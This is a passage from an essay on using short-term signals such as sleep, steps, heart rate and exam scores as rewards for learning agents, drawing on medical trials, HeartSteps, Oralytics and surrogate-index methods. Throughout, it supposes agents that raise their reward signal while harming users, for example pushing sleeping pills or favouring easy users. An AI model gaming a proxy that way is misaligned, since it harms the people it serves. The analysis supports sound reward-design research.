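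Chen and colleagues built a similar example about heart drugs, which Yin and colleagues repeat with its numbers. The probabilities are invented, and the drug affects survival only through heart rhythm. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm from 2% to 99%, but this hardly affects their survival, since 98% survive without a normal rhythm and 99% with one. For the other 30%, survival depends almost entirely on rhythm. None survive without a normal rhythm and 98% survive with one, but the drug lowers their chance of having it from 98% to 79%. Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points, and a normal rhythm raises the chance of survival by 30 points on average, yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points.

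An agent can easily improve the signal while harming people by focusing on those whose signals are easiest to raise. A fitness-coaching agent rewarded for total exercise might send its best ideas to keen runners, who always follow them, and give everyone else dull suggestions that lead them to quit. The runners are also the most likely to injure themselves by exercising more.

A change can also help people while making the signal worse. A reader of Andrew Gelman's blog started taking the train to work and noticed that his car's average fuel economy had dropped by two to four miles per gallon. He was filling the tank about every two weeks instead of once or twice a week, but his remaining driving was to the station, all in stop-start city traffic. An agent rewarded for miles per gallon would have learned to keep him off the train. Users can't report this kind of mistake because they never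 see the better option.

### Harm to some people inside a good average

An intervention can also help people on average while harming many of them. Ma and colleagues call this the individual surrogate paradox when the harm doesn't show up in the surrogate. In their simplest version, the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, and a better surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse, but the treatment makes the outcome worse for some people. They mention warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with a certain irregular heartbeat but can cause fatal bleeding.

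Ma and colleagues invented an example in which a treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points overall but harms 23.5% of patients. The Prentice criterion still holds exactly, because the harms and benefits balance out at each level of the surrogate. Of the existing standards they examined, only one rules this problem out without further assumptions. It requires the treatment to have its entire effect through a surrogate with just two levels, good and bad, and the guarantee no longer holds if there are three.

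To discuss who is helped and who is harmed, statisticians compare what would happen to the same person under each treatment. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced a method for this, principal stratification, in 2002. It groups people by the pair of surrogate values they would have under the two treatments, according to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates. If the signal is either good or bad, there are four groups. In the sleep coach's case, some users would sleep well under both policies, some under neither, some only under the new policy, and some only under the old one.

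One of Frangakis and Rubin's requirements is causal necessity, where the treatment can affect the true outcome only if it affects the surrogate. The new policy should then make no difference to the wellbeing of users who would sleep well under both policies, or badly under both. If it does, it must affect them in some way other than through sleep.

The pill policy can pass this test. If, as before, it affects only the users whose sleep it changes, causal necessity holds at the level of these groups, but the policy still improves sleep and reduces wellbeing. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that such a surrogate can produce the paradox.

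Nobody can see which group a user belongs to, because the company can't run both policies on her for the same three months. A user who sleeps well with pills might have slept well without them. Researchers have to estimate the size of each group using assumptions they can't fully check against the data. One common assumption is that nobody would sleep well only under the old policy. The equivalent assumption would be wrong for the maths tutor, whose new version reduces practice for almost a third of pupils.

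### Conditions that rule out the paradox

Statisticians have proposed several sets of conditions under which a positive effect on the surrogate guarantees that the true outcome doesn't get worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* gives a compact version:

1. People with a higher signal have better outcomes.
2. Whatever threshold we choose, at least as many people exceed it under the new policy as under the old one.
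3. At any given level of the signal, people do at least as well under the new policy as under the old one.

The reason these conditions are enough takes only two steps. Let m₀(s) be the average outcome of people with signal s under the old policy, and m₁(s) the same under the new one. Then

average T under the new policy = average of m₁(S) over the new signals

≥ average of m₀(S) over the new signals

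≥ average of m₀(S) over the old signals = average T under the old policy

The first inequality follows from condition 3. The second follows from conditions 1 and 2, because the new policy shifts the signals upwards and higher signals are associated with better outcomes. The argument doesn't require the signal to cause anything, so confounding can't invalidate it as long as all three conditions hold.

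Earlier bedtimes meet all three conditions. The pills fail condition 3, because good sleepers are less likely to feel well with them than without them. The maths tutor fails condition 2, because every pupil practises for at least three hours a week under the old version but only 70% do under the new one. The company could have discovered that within a week, without test scores, by looking at the whole spread of practice times and not just the average.

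Condition 2 is the only one a company can check from the signal alone, but meeting it gives little reassurance. If the keen pupils had gone from five hours to six and the struggling ones from six to five, the share practising for six hours would have risen from 30% to 70%. Nothing in the distribution of hours would have suggested that the pupils who most needed practice were getting less.

To check all three conditions for a new policy, the company has to measure the true outcome under that policy, so the conditions are useful mainly if a result from one experiment carries over to the next. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out that this requires the relationship between signal and outcome to stay exactly the same, which is "unlikely to reflect reality". The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a policy can break one without causing harm. *A Functional-Class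 Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes that researchers have had little practical guidance on what to conclude when a condition fails.

Yin and colleagues found a condition that researchers can check before measuring the outcome under the new treatment. It applies when S and T are each either good (1) or bad (0) and the treatment affects T only through S. Researchers need records of both S and T under the old treatment, records of S under the new one, and an estimate from elsewhere of c, the average causal effect of S on T. The paradox is impossible if c is greater than the smaller of these two sums:

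2 × P(T = 1, S = 1 | old) + P(T = 0, S = 0 | old)

P(S = 0 | new) + P(T = 1, S = 1 | old)

For the sleep coach with earlier bedtimes, the sums are 0.94 and 0.62. Good sleepers feel well 30 percentage points more often than bad sleepers, so c is 0.30 even if sleep causes the whole gap. That is less than half of what the condition requires. In the invented heart-drug example, c is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.37, so the condition correctly fails to rule out the paradox.

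No better condition is possible using only this information, because whenever c falls below the threshold, Yin and colleagues can construct a population that fits all the data and in which the treatment does harm. They show that the surrogate's average benefit must be large enough, not just positive.

For real treatments, that amount can be very large. Yin and colleagues applied the condition to a separate part of ACCORD, in which 4,733 people received intensive or standard blood pressure treatment. After a year, average systolic pressure was 119.3 mm Hg in the intensive group and 133.5 in the standard group. To rule out the paradox, normal blood pressure would have to raise a patient's chance of surviving ten years by 68.8 percentage points. Using a global estimate of deaths due to high blood pressure, they put the actual effect at 1.35 points. If the treatment might also affect survival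 other than through blood pressure, the required effect rises to 92.7 points, which they consider impossible for any disease short of a pandemic.

Blood pressure fails this condition even though it is one of the best surrogates in medicine. The condition has to rule out harm in every population that fits the data, including very strange ones in which the treatment helps exactly the people who don't need it and harms exactly those who do. A company that insisted on this standard would reject almost every grounded reward, because few signals affect what people want strongly enough to meet it.

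It may be more useful to ask how likely the paradox is. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier measures that use past trials to estimate the chance that the next one will have a positive effect on the surrogate and a negative effect on the outcome. This chance depends on how large the two effects usually are and how closely they correlate. The paradox is unlikely when treatments typically have large benefits on both measures, even if the correlation is weak, but it can happen despite a strong correlation when the benefits are close to zero.

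Based on the sleep coach's first five experiments, the calculation gives roughly a 2% chance that the next policy will improve sleep but reduce wellbeing. It assumes that the next policy comes from the same population as the first five, but the pills came from a different one. The method of Shafie Khorassani and colleagues partly addresses this by calculating the risk separately for groups such as older and younger patients. This helps when the next trial has different people in it, but not when the treatment works in a new way, as fluoride and the pills did.

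A more cautious approach is to prepare for the worst case. Nobody can observe the same person under both treatments, so many patterns of individual benefit and harm fit the same trial. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that considers a range of these patterns and chooses the version of the surrogate that best predicts individual effects under the least favourable one. When the data allow the surrogate and the outcome to move in opposite directions, the method shrinks the surrogate's weight towards zero. This makes the surrogate less useful when the worst case isn't true.

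A reward built this way would give an agent less to learn from when there was little evidence. A cautious designer might give practice time a weight close to zero and have to wait for the test scores.

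## Heart rate, sleep, steps and exam results put to the test

Silver and Sutton suggest heart rate, sleep duration and steps as rewards for a fitness assistant, and exam results for a language tutor. All four predict good outcomes to some extent. But an agent would try to change them, and randomised trials show that the effect on outcomes depends on both which signal people change and how they change it.

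### Resting heart rate

People with a lower resting heart rate tend to live longer. Zhang and colleagues (2016) pooled 46 studies of the general population and found that each extra ten beats per minute was associated with a 9% higher risk of death. Fitness is one reason, since regular exercise lowers resting heart rate, but smoking, stress and illness raise it.

The drug ivabradine allows an unusually clean test of whether a slower pulse is good in itself. It slows the heart's natural pacemaker without changing blood pressure or the force of each beat (Perna, Vagnarelli and colleagues, 2016, *Heart rate modulation in stable coronary artery disease without clinical heart failure*). Three large trials, BEAUTIFUL, SHIFT and SIGNIFY, compared it with a placebo. The figures for BEAUTIFUL come from the main report by Fox and colleagues, those for SHIFT from the main report by Swedberg and colleagues,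 and most of those for SIGNIFY from *The Role of Ivabradine in the Management of Angina Pectoris*.

| Trial | Patients | Heart rate on the drug | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAUTIFUL (2008) | 10,917 with coronary disease and a weakened heart | About 6 beats lower | No difference in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions combined |
| SHIFT (2010) | 6,505 with heart failure and a pulse of at least 70 | About 9 beats lower | Cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure 18% less common |
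| SIGNIFY (2014) | 19,102 with coronary disease, a pulse of at least 70 and no heart failure | About 10 beats lower | Cardiovascular death or heart attack 8% more common (95% interval from 4% less to 20% more) |

In the BEAUTIFUL trial, heart rate predicted death, but lowering it with ivabradine didn't prevent deaths. Patients in the placebo group with a pulse of 70 or more had a 34% higher risk of cardiovascular death than those with a slower one. *Ivabradine*, a review of the drug, notes that patients who started with a pulse above 70 had fewer admissions for heart attacks on the drug. The SIGNIFY trial then recruited only people with a pulse of at least 70 and found no such benefit.

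Among the 12,049 SIGNIFY patients whose angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) limited their daily activities, 7.6% of those taking ivabradine had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 6.5% of those on placebo. Yet the drug improved angina symptoms in the trial. An agent rewarded for both a slower pulse and less chest pain would have recommended it to these patients.

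The harm may have been due to chance, because it appeared in one subgroup of a trial with no clear effect overall. *A genetic model of ivabradine recapitulates results from randomized clinical trials* examined people with a genetic variant that slows the heart in much the same way as the drug. It found no sign that the variant causes heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. The variant lowered the risk of heart failure but raised the risk of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. *Expert Consensus on Ivabradine-based Therapy for Heart Rate Management* suggests that the harm may have occurred because many SIGNIFY patients took a higher dose than usual.

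Ivabradine probably helped in SHIFT because a slower pulse gives a failing heart more time to fill. None of the three trials included healthy people trying to get fit, so we can't learn from them what a slower pulse would do for a typical user of a fitness assistant. But they show that the same fall in heart rate can help one group of patients and do nothing for another. If an assistant lowers a user's heart rate by getting her to exercise, the exercise is probably good for her, but much of the benefit may have little to do with her pulse.

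### Steps and exercise

Many studies have found that active people live longer. *Daily steps and all-cause mortality* combined 15 studies of 47,471 adults, of whom 3,013 died over about seven years. People in the least active quarter typically took around 3,550 steps a day. In a larger review, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47% lower risk of death than those who took 2,000.

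Studies disagree about whether the benefit keeps growing at higher step counts. *How to Keep the Balance between Red and Processed Meat Intake*, which pooled five studies of steps, found that each additional 2,000 steps was associated with a 17% lower risk, with no sign of levelling off. *Step by step* found that the risk fell steeply up to 8,000 or 9,000 steps and only slightly after that. This disagreement matters for a reward of one point per thousand steps, because such a reward values going from 12,000 to 14,000 steps as highly as going from 3,000 to 5,000. How people spread their steps over the week may matter less. *Association of Daily Step Patterns With Mortality in US Adults* (Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2023) found that people who reached 8,000 steps on only one or two days a week also had a substantially lower risk of death.

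People who are already ill walk less, so exercise can't account for all of a 47% difference. Researchers often leave out deaths in the first year or two to reduce this problem, but heart and lung disease can slow people down for much longer.

The strongest randomised evidence that exercise prolongs life comes from the CHALLENGE trial, which Courneya and colleagues reported in 2025. They studied 889 people who had completed surgery and chemotherapy for colon cancer. Half received health education materials, and the other half also had three years of coaching and supervised exercise. After eight years, 90.3% of the exercise group were alive, compared with 83.2% of the others. The death rate was 37% lower, with a 95% interval from 6% to 57%. Exercise also caused harm that a step counter doesn't record, as 18.5% of the exercise group had muscle, joint or bone problems, compared with 11.5% of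 the others.

Trials in other groups have found smaller benefits or different ones. In Norway, Stensvold and colleagues (2020) assigned 1,567 people in their seventies to five years of supervised training or to ordinary advice to be active. About 4.5% of the training groups died, compared with 4.7% of the advice group. But the advice group also exercised a good deal, so the trial compared two fairly active groups. Pahor and colleagues (2014) studied 1,635 inactive people aged 70 to 89 and measured whether they could still walk 400 metres. Over about two and a half years, 30.1% of those on an exercise programme lost this ability at some point, compared with 35.5% of those who had health education. For a user who gets out of breath on hills, being able to walk some distance is closer to what she wants than a step count is.

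These trials support exercise programmes more directly than they support higher step counts. People in CHALLENGE could choose their own aerobic exercise, including kinds that a step counter mostly misses. An agent could also raise a user's step count without giving her much exercise, for instance by suggesting many short strolls round the house.

### Sleep duration

Sleep differs from steps in that both too little and too much are associated with worse health. Cappuccio and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of more than a million people and found that short sleepers had a 12% higher risk of death than people who slept a normal amount, while long sleepers had a 30% higher risk. Long sleep may often be a symptom of illness rather than its cause, but these figures still give no reason to reward every extra hour of sleep.

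Real trials have tested sleeping pills like those the hypothetical sleep coach turned to. Glass and colleagues (2005) reviewed 24 trials of sleeping pills in people over 60. The pills added about 25 minutes of sleep a night. But people taking them were nearly four times as likely to report daytime fatigue, and nearly five times as likely to have problems such as memory loss or confusion.

Cognitive behavioural therapy, the main behavioural treatment for insomnia, teaches people to keep regular hours, get out of bed when they can't sleep, and often spend less time in bed at first. Trauer and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 trials and found that people fell asleep 19 minutes sooner and spent 26 fewer minutes awake during the night. They slept less than eight minutes longer in total, partly because they went to bed later or got up earlier.

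The pills look about three times as good as the therapy when judged by sleep duration. This comparison is rough because the two reviews covered different patients, but it suggests that an agent rewarded for hours of sleep would have little reason to recommend the therapy. The agent might even learn to avoid the therapy, which involves cutting time in bed and can reduce sleep in the first weeks.

Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia can have large benefits that sleep duration doesn't capture. Irwin and colleagues (2022) gave either the therapy or general education about sleep to 291 people over 60 who had insomnia but weren't depressed. Over three years, 12.2% of the therapy group developed depression, compared with 25.9% of the education group. A reward that included how alert users felt the next day might also have favoured the therapy, because sleeping pills often leave people groggy.

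### Exam results

In a school experiment, pupils who practised with AI tutors got higher practice scores but learned the same amount or less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied almost a thousand high school pupils in mathematics lessons. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints instead of answers. The rest practised without AI, and then everyone took an exam without help. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* compares the results with those of pupils who had no AI.

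| | Practice score | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The researchers think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting answers from it without learning how to work them out. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores with it did no better in the exam than pupils who had never used it. A company that rewarded its tutor for practice scores would have correctly preferred GPT Tutor to the ordinary chatbot, but it would also have preferred either chatbot to none, even though neither improved exam results.

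Silver and Sutton propose exam results as a reward, not practice scores. In this experiment, the exam revealed the problem because pupils took it without the tutor's help. An exam soon after practice may still overstate how much pupils will remember, so Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students take tests without AI immediately after studying a topic and again a week later.

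Exams are a substitute for what pupils and parents want, such as lasting skills or a decent job. Several large studies have followed children into adulthood to see whether teaching that raises test scores also improves their lives. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) used school and tax records for 2.5 million American children and found that teachers who were better at raising test scores also raised their pupils' later earnings. One year with a teacher one standard deviation above average, or better than about 84% of teachers, was associated with 1.3% higher earnings at age 28. The researchers couldn't randomly assign teachers, so the result depends on how well they adjusted for differences between pupils.

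In a Tennessee experiment, schools randomly assigned more than 11,000 children to classes in their first years. Chetty and colleagues (2011) found that children from kindergarten classes with higher scores earned more as adults, although their advantage in test scores had mostly disappeared by their early teens. Anyone judging those classes by test scores ten years later would have concluded that they made little difference.

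Test scores can also rise without earnings rising. Dobbie and Fryer (2020) studied charter schools in Texas, which receive public money but operate independently. The strictest, known as "No Excuses" schools, raised test scores and sent more pupils to four-year colleges, but had little or no measurable effect on earnings. Jackson (2018) found that teachers also affect attendance, suspensions and course grades, and that these effects are better predictors of whether pupils finish high school than effects on test scores are. The two kinds of effect are only weakly related, so a reward based on test scores alone would miss much of what good teachers do.

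Test scores become less informative when schools are under pressure to raise them. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and penalties for schools. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared its results with those of a national test that carried neither. In two years, ten-year-olds' reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil above three quarters of the original group. Their scores on the national test didn't improve. Much of the gain probably came from practising for that particular test.

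Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious answer patterns on tests in Chicago schools and estimated that serious cheating by teachers or other staff occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

A language tutor could produce the same kind of inflated gain without cheating, by drilling the phrases that come up most often in one exam. Its designers could check for this by giving some pupils a different exam or having them talk to a Spanish speaker for ten minutes.

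### HeartSteps and the first half hour

Designers of health apps have already had to choose measured rewards for agents that learn from their users. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, has been tested in a series of trials. Up to five times a day, it sends a suggestion, such as a short walk, that suits the user's location and current activity. In the first trial, the app decided at random each time whether to send one. This design is called a micro-randomised trial because it randomises hundreds of small decisions for each person instead of one treatment.

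In the second version, a learning algorithm made the decisions for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, give its reward as

R_t = log(steps in the 30 minutes after decision t)

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional increase in steps. Going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the first adds about one minute of walking and the second about ten.

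Half an hour is short enough to connect the steps to a particular suggestion, but too short to show whether users are getting tired of suggestions. The designers therefore added a measure of recent suggestions, which they call dosage:

X_{t+1} = 0.95 X_t + (1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, otherwise 0)

If the app always sends a suggestion, X climbs towards 20. A day without any would then lower it to about 15.5. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would raise the reward and compares this with a threshold that depends on X and represents the harm to later rewards. The more likely it is that the benefit exceeds the threshold, the more likely the app is to send the suggestion. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Did we personalize?* that the designers kept the probability of sending between 20% and 80%, so either choice was always possible.

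The first trial, with 37 inactive adults, shows how hard it is to infer a lasting benefit from the short-term signal. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) reported that suggestions had a substantial effect on steps in the next half hour. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) estimated that they added 69 steps to the daily average in the sixth and final week, but the 95% interval ran from 107 fewer to 245 more. Suggestions early in the trial may have had a larger effect, of about 344 steps, which then faded. With so few people, the trial can't show whether suggestions changed their habits. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) points out that activity in the sixth week is only a proxy for a lasting habit.

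Members of the HeartSteps team have since chosen a different reward, a weekly score from 12 questions about how people feel about being active. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, a trial that uses this reward and was due to start in autumn 2026, with 75 people using the learning system for 36 weeks. The designers reason that prompts can increase activity for a while without creating a habit, and that people who enjoy exercise are more likely to continue.

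The algorithm will have to determine which of 12 possible suggestions in a week affected one score. Some users won't answer the questions, so the algorithm will estimate missing scores from other data such as steps. The designers model the burden of suggestions separately. In their model, badly timed suggestions make the app seem less useful, which reduces engagement the following week and lowers the score the week after.

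The new reward is harder to learn from, but it measures something users care about in itself. It is less certain whether it is also a good surrogate for long-term activity. Earlier studies found that people who felt more positive about exercise went on to do more of it, but this doesn't prove that an app that improves those feelings will also increase exercise.

### Oralytics and the toothbrush

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging them to brush well. An electric toothbrush supplies the signal. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality as

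Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. The cap at 180 prevents the algorithm from gaining anything by getting people to brush for more than three minutes. Dentists recommend two minutes, so the formula still rewards a third.

The algorithm learns from a different number, the brushing quality minus a cost for sending too many messages:

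R = Q − C

C is zero if the app doesn't send a message. If it does, the designers planned to subtract 100 if the user has recently been brushing well (an average quality above 111) and has received messages more than half of the time. They would subtract another 100 for anyone who has received messages more than 80% of the time. Recent days count for more in the averages for both brushing quality and messages received.

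Suppose someone who usually brushes well gets a message and brushes for 130 seconds, pressing too hard for ten of them. Her brushing quality is 120. The reward is 20 if she has recently received messages 60% of the time, and −80 if 90% of the time. Without a message, the same brushing would have earned a reward of 120.

The designers call R a "surrogate reward", but they judge the algorithm by Q. In simulations, algorithms with no penalty for sending messages produced the lowest brushing quality, partly because the designers built the simulated users to respond less after getting too many messages. The simulations show that the penalty works if people react this way, but they don't test whether people do.

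Brushing quality is itself a surrogate for dental health. The designers considered including how evenly people brushed different parts of the mouth, but left it out because the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of sessions. Someone could get a perfect score by brushing the same few teeth for three minutes. Dentists can measure outcomes closer to disease. *Smartphone-Based Telemonitoring for Better Oral Health With Toothbrushes* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a six-month randomised trial, compared toothbrushes by how much they reduced plaque and bad breath. Nobody can measure plaque twice a day at home, but a clinic could check whether the brushing score predicts it.

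The first trial of the learning algorithm enrolled 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024, each for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports usable data for 72 of them. The researchers used a method that Ghosh and colleagues had developed for HeartSteps to check whether the algorithm had really learned when messages help. They reran the algorithm 500 times in simulations where messages made no difference in a given situation, and compared what it seemed to learn there with what it had learned in the trial.

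Some of the patterns the algorithm learned were real. It learned that messages helped in the evening when someone had been brushing badly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that they didn't help in the morning when someone was already brushing well, had received more messages and had recently opened the app. It appeared to learn that messages helped in another situation too, but that pattern was probably chance. These results concern brushing, so they don't show whether anyone had less tooth decay.

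A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a simpler problem with the timing of the messages, which the app based on when people said they usually brushed. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which someone both received a message and brushed, the brushing came first, so the message couldn't have influenced it. The reward still paired that brushing with the message, which made useful messages harder to detect. It didn't necessarily make useless ones look good, because the app sent messages partly at random. A new version of the app adjusts the timing to each person's habits, and the researchers are testing it in another randomised trial.

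### Medicare's payments for measured outcomes

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, is now applying a similar idea to payments. It usually pays doctors for the services they provide. In December 2025, CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, announced a voluntary ten-year model called ACCESS, due to start in July 2026. Organisations that join receive regular payments for managing long-term conditions with the help of technology. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, full payment depends on measured results, such as better control of blood pressure.

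The model covers conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. Open Minds' *Medicare Chronic Care Management Model To Test Technology-Supported Care Plus Outcomes-Aligned Payments* describes the targets as either improvement from a patient's starting point or control of the condition. Patients may use wearable monitors and coaching apps. Payments depend on results across all the patients an organisation enrols, according to AAFP's *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model*.

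ACCESS pays organisations and doesn't train agents, but an organisation that uses an AI coach would have an obvious reason to train it on the measures that determine its income. Some of these measures, such as blood pressure and patients' reports of pain, are fairly strong.

Comparing patients with their own starting point can reward care that does nothing. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so if an organisation enrols people after an unusually high reading, the next reading will probably be lower even without treatment. A coach could also lower the later reading by telling patients to sit quietly for ten minutes first. That is good practice if they also rested before the first reading, but otherwise it makes the treatment look better than it is. Measuring a randomly chosen group of similar patients who receive ordinary care would correct for the drop that happens without treatment,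 and taking every reading in the same way would correct for the effect of resting.

### Verdicts by signal and intervention

The table gives a separate verdict for each way of changing a signal. The verdict is "unproven" where no trial has compared the signal with the true outcome, even if the signal seems sensible.

| Signal | How people change it | Does a better signal mean a better outcome? |
|---|---|---|
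| Resting heart rate | Ivabradine, in heart failure with a fast pulse | Yes, fewer deaths and hospital admissions combined |
| Resting heart rate | Ivabradine, in coronary disease without heart failure | No, and possibly harmful for some people with angina |
| Physical activity | Supervised exercise after colon cancer | Yes, longer survival |
| Physical activity | Exercise programmes for inactive older people | Yes for walking ability, unproven for survival |
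| Steps in the next half hour | Phone suggestions | Unproven for lasting activity |
| Sleep duration | Sleeping pills | Often not, because of daytime side effects |
| Sleep duration | Behavioural treatment | The benefit is much larger than the extra sleep suggests |
| Practice scores | A chatbot that gives answers | No, pupils learn less |
| Exam results without help | Better teaching | Often, though some gains don't raise earnings |
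| Exam results without help | Drilling for one high-stakes test | Much less than the scores suggest |
| Brushing quality | Phone messages | Unproven for dental disease |
| Blood pressure | Established drugs | Yes, fewer strokes |
| Blood pressure | A new AI coach | Plausible, but unproven for strokes |

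## Short-term signals in place of long-term outcomes

Nobody knows whether messages about brushing prevent tooth decay, or whether an AI coach prevents strokes, mainly because it would take years to find out. If designers used these outcomes as the reward, an agent would learn very slowly, because each reward might arrive only after five years.

Suppose a health coach gives a user one piece of advice a day and learns only after five years whether she is healthy. The coach has to divide the credit for that one result among some 1,800 pieces of advice and everything else that happened to her, such as a new job or a divorce. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. If one kind of advice raises the chance of good health from 50% to 50.1%, an experiment would need about four million people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

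The result may also come too late to use. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) defines "long-term" relative to how often a firm acts. A firm that chooses a new policy every year can't wait for three-year revenue before making the next choice. Online companies routinely have this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from early signals.

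### How a surrogate index works

A company with several early signals has to decide how much weight to give each. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) takes the weights from older data. The method needs a new experiment, which records the early signals but not yet the outcome, and older records that contain both. The older records needn't come from an experiment.

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome T from the early signals S and from background characteristics X, such as age.
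2. Use the model to predict T for everyone in the new experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Average the index under the new policy and under the old one, and subtract.

Suppose a language tutor's designers want to know how many pupils will still be able to hold a conversation in Spanish in two years. In the older records, each extra exam mark goes with 0.5 percentage points more pupils who can, and each extra day of practice a week goes with 4 points more. A new version of the tutor raises exam results by 6 marks but cuts practice by half a day. The estimated long-term effect is

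0.5 × 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point

The index also gives every pupil a score within weeks, so it could serve as a reward. In Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, designers could use it to set the reward network's weights from past outcomes instead of users' satisfaction.

### What the index assumes

Random assignment takes care of one assumption, that the two groups in the new experiment are comparable. The other two are harder to meet.

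One of these conditions, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy, is Prentice's central criterion applied to all the signals together, among people with the same background characteristics. Several signals together can meet this condition even when none would alone. For example, a shop that records only clicks can't tell an informative advertisement from clickbait, but it may be able to if it also records how long visitors stay. The index will still miss any benefit that none of its signals capture, as exam results miss much of what good teachers do.

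Hidden causes that affect both the signals and the outcome, as stress did in the sleep example, can also violate surrogacy. The index may then overstate the benefit or predict a benefit where there is harm, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for such cases.

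The remaining assumption, comparability, is that people with the same signals and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the older records as in the experiment. Yang and colleagues give the example of a newspaper, where devoted subscribers might have been the only ones who read certain sections. If a promotion gets less devoted people to read those sections too, the index will predict that these people stay as long as the devoted ones did.

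Some mismatches between the experiment and the older records do not bias the estimated difference between groups. If everyone in the experiment does 3 points worse than the records suggest, both groups shift by the same amount and the difference stays the same. The estimate becomes biased when a given change in the signal no longer predicts the same change in the outcome. Suppose an extra exam mark is now worth only 0.2 points instead of 0.5. A tutor that raises results by 2 marks looks 0.6 points better than it is, while one that raises them by 20 marks looks 6 points better than it is. Training favours large effects on the signal, so it also makes this error larger.

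Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two sets of data alone, because nobody has yet measured the outcome in the experiment.

### Nine years of results from a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomised trial whose long-term results they already knew. The trial evaluated GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside county, the trial offered the programme to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points.

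Athey and colleagues tested whether anyone could have known this sooner. They set aside Riverside's later results and built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
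| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters the programme's benefit looked almost twice as large as it turned out to be, because it later shrank. The index correctly adjusted for this by using records from the other counties, which showed how well early employment usually predicts later employment. For earnings, it predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the actual gain was $249.

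This was a fairly easy test. The first six quarters made up a sixth of the outcome, so the index had to predict only the rest. The older records also came from the same state and programme. Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough, and one was not, only because they had the nine-year results.

With those results they could also test the assumptions. After adjusting for six quarters of signals, the programme's remaining effect on employment was only 0.4 points, which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability failed, because employment was about 1 point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records, a gap too large to be explained by chance. If the gap was about the same for everyone, it would have cancelled out when they compared the two groups, which may be why the prediction was still good.

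Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that the next job-training programme can be judged within two years.

### Paying training centres for early employment

The US government also used early employment to judge job training, but this measure worked badly there. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a programme of the 1980s and 1990s, training centres could earn rewards based on their trainees' employment and wages soon after training.

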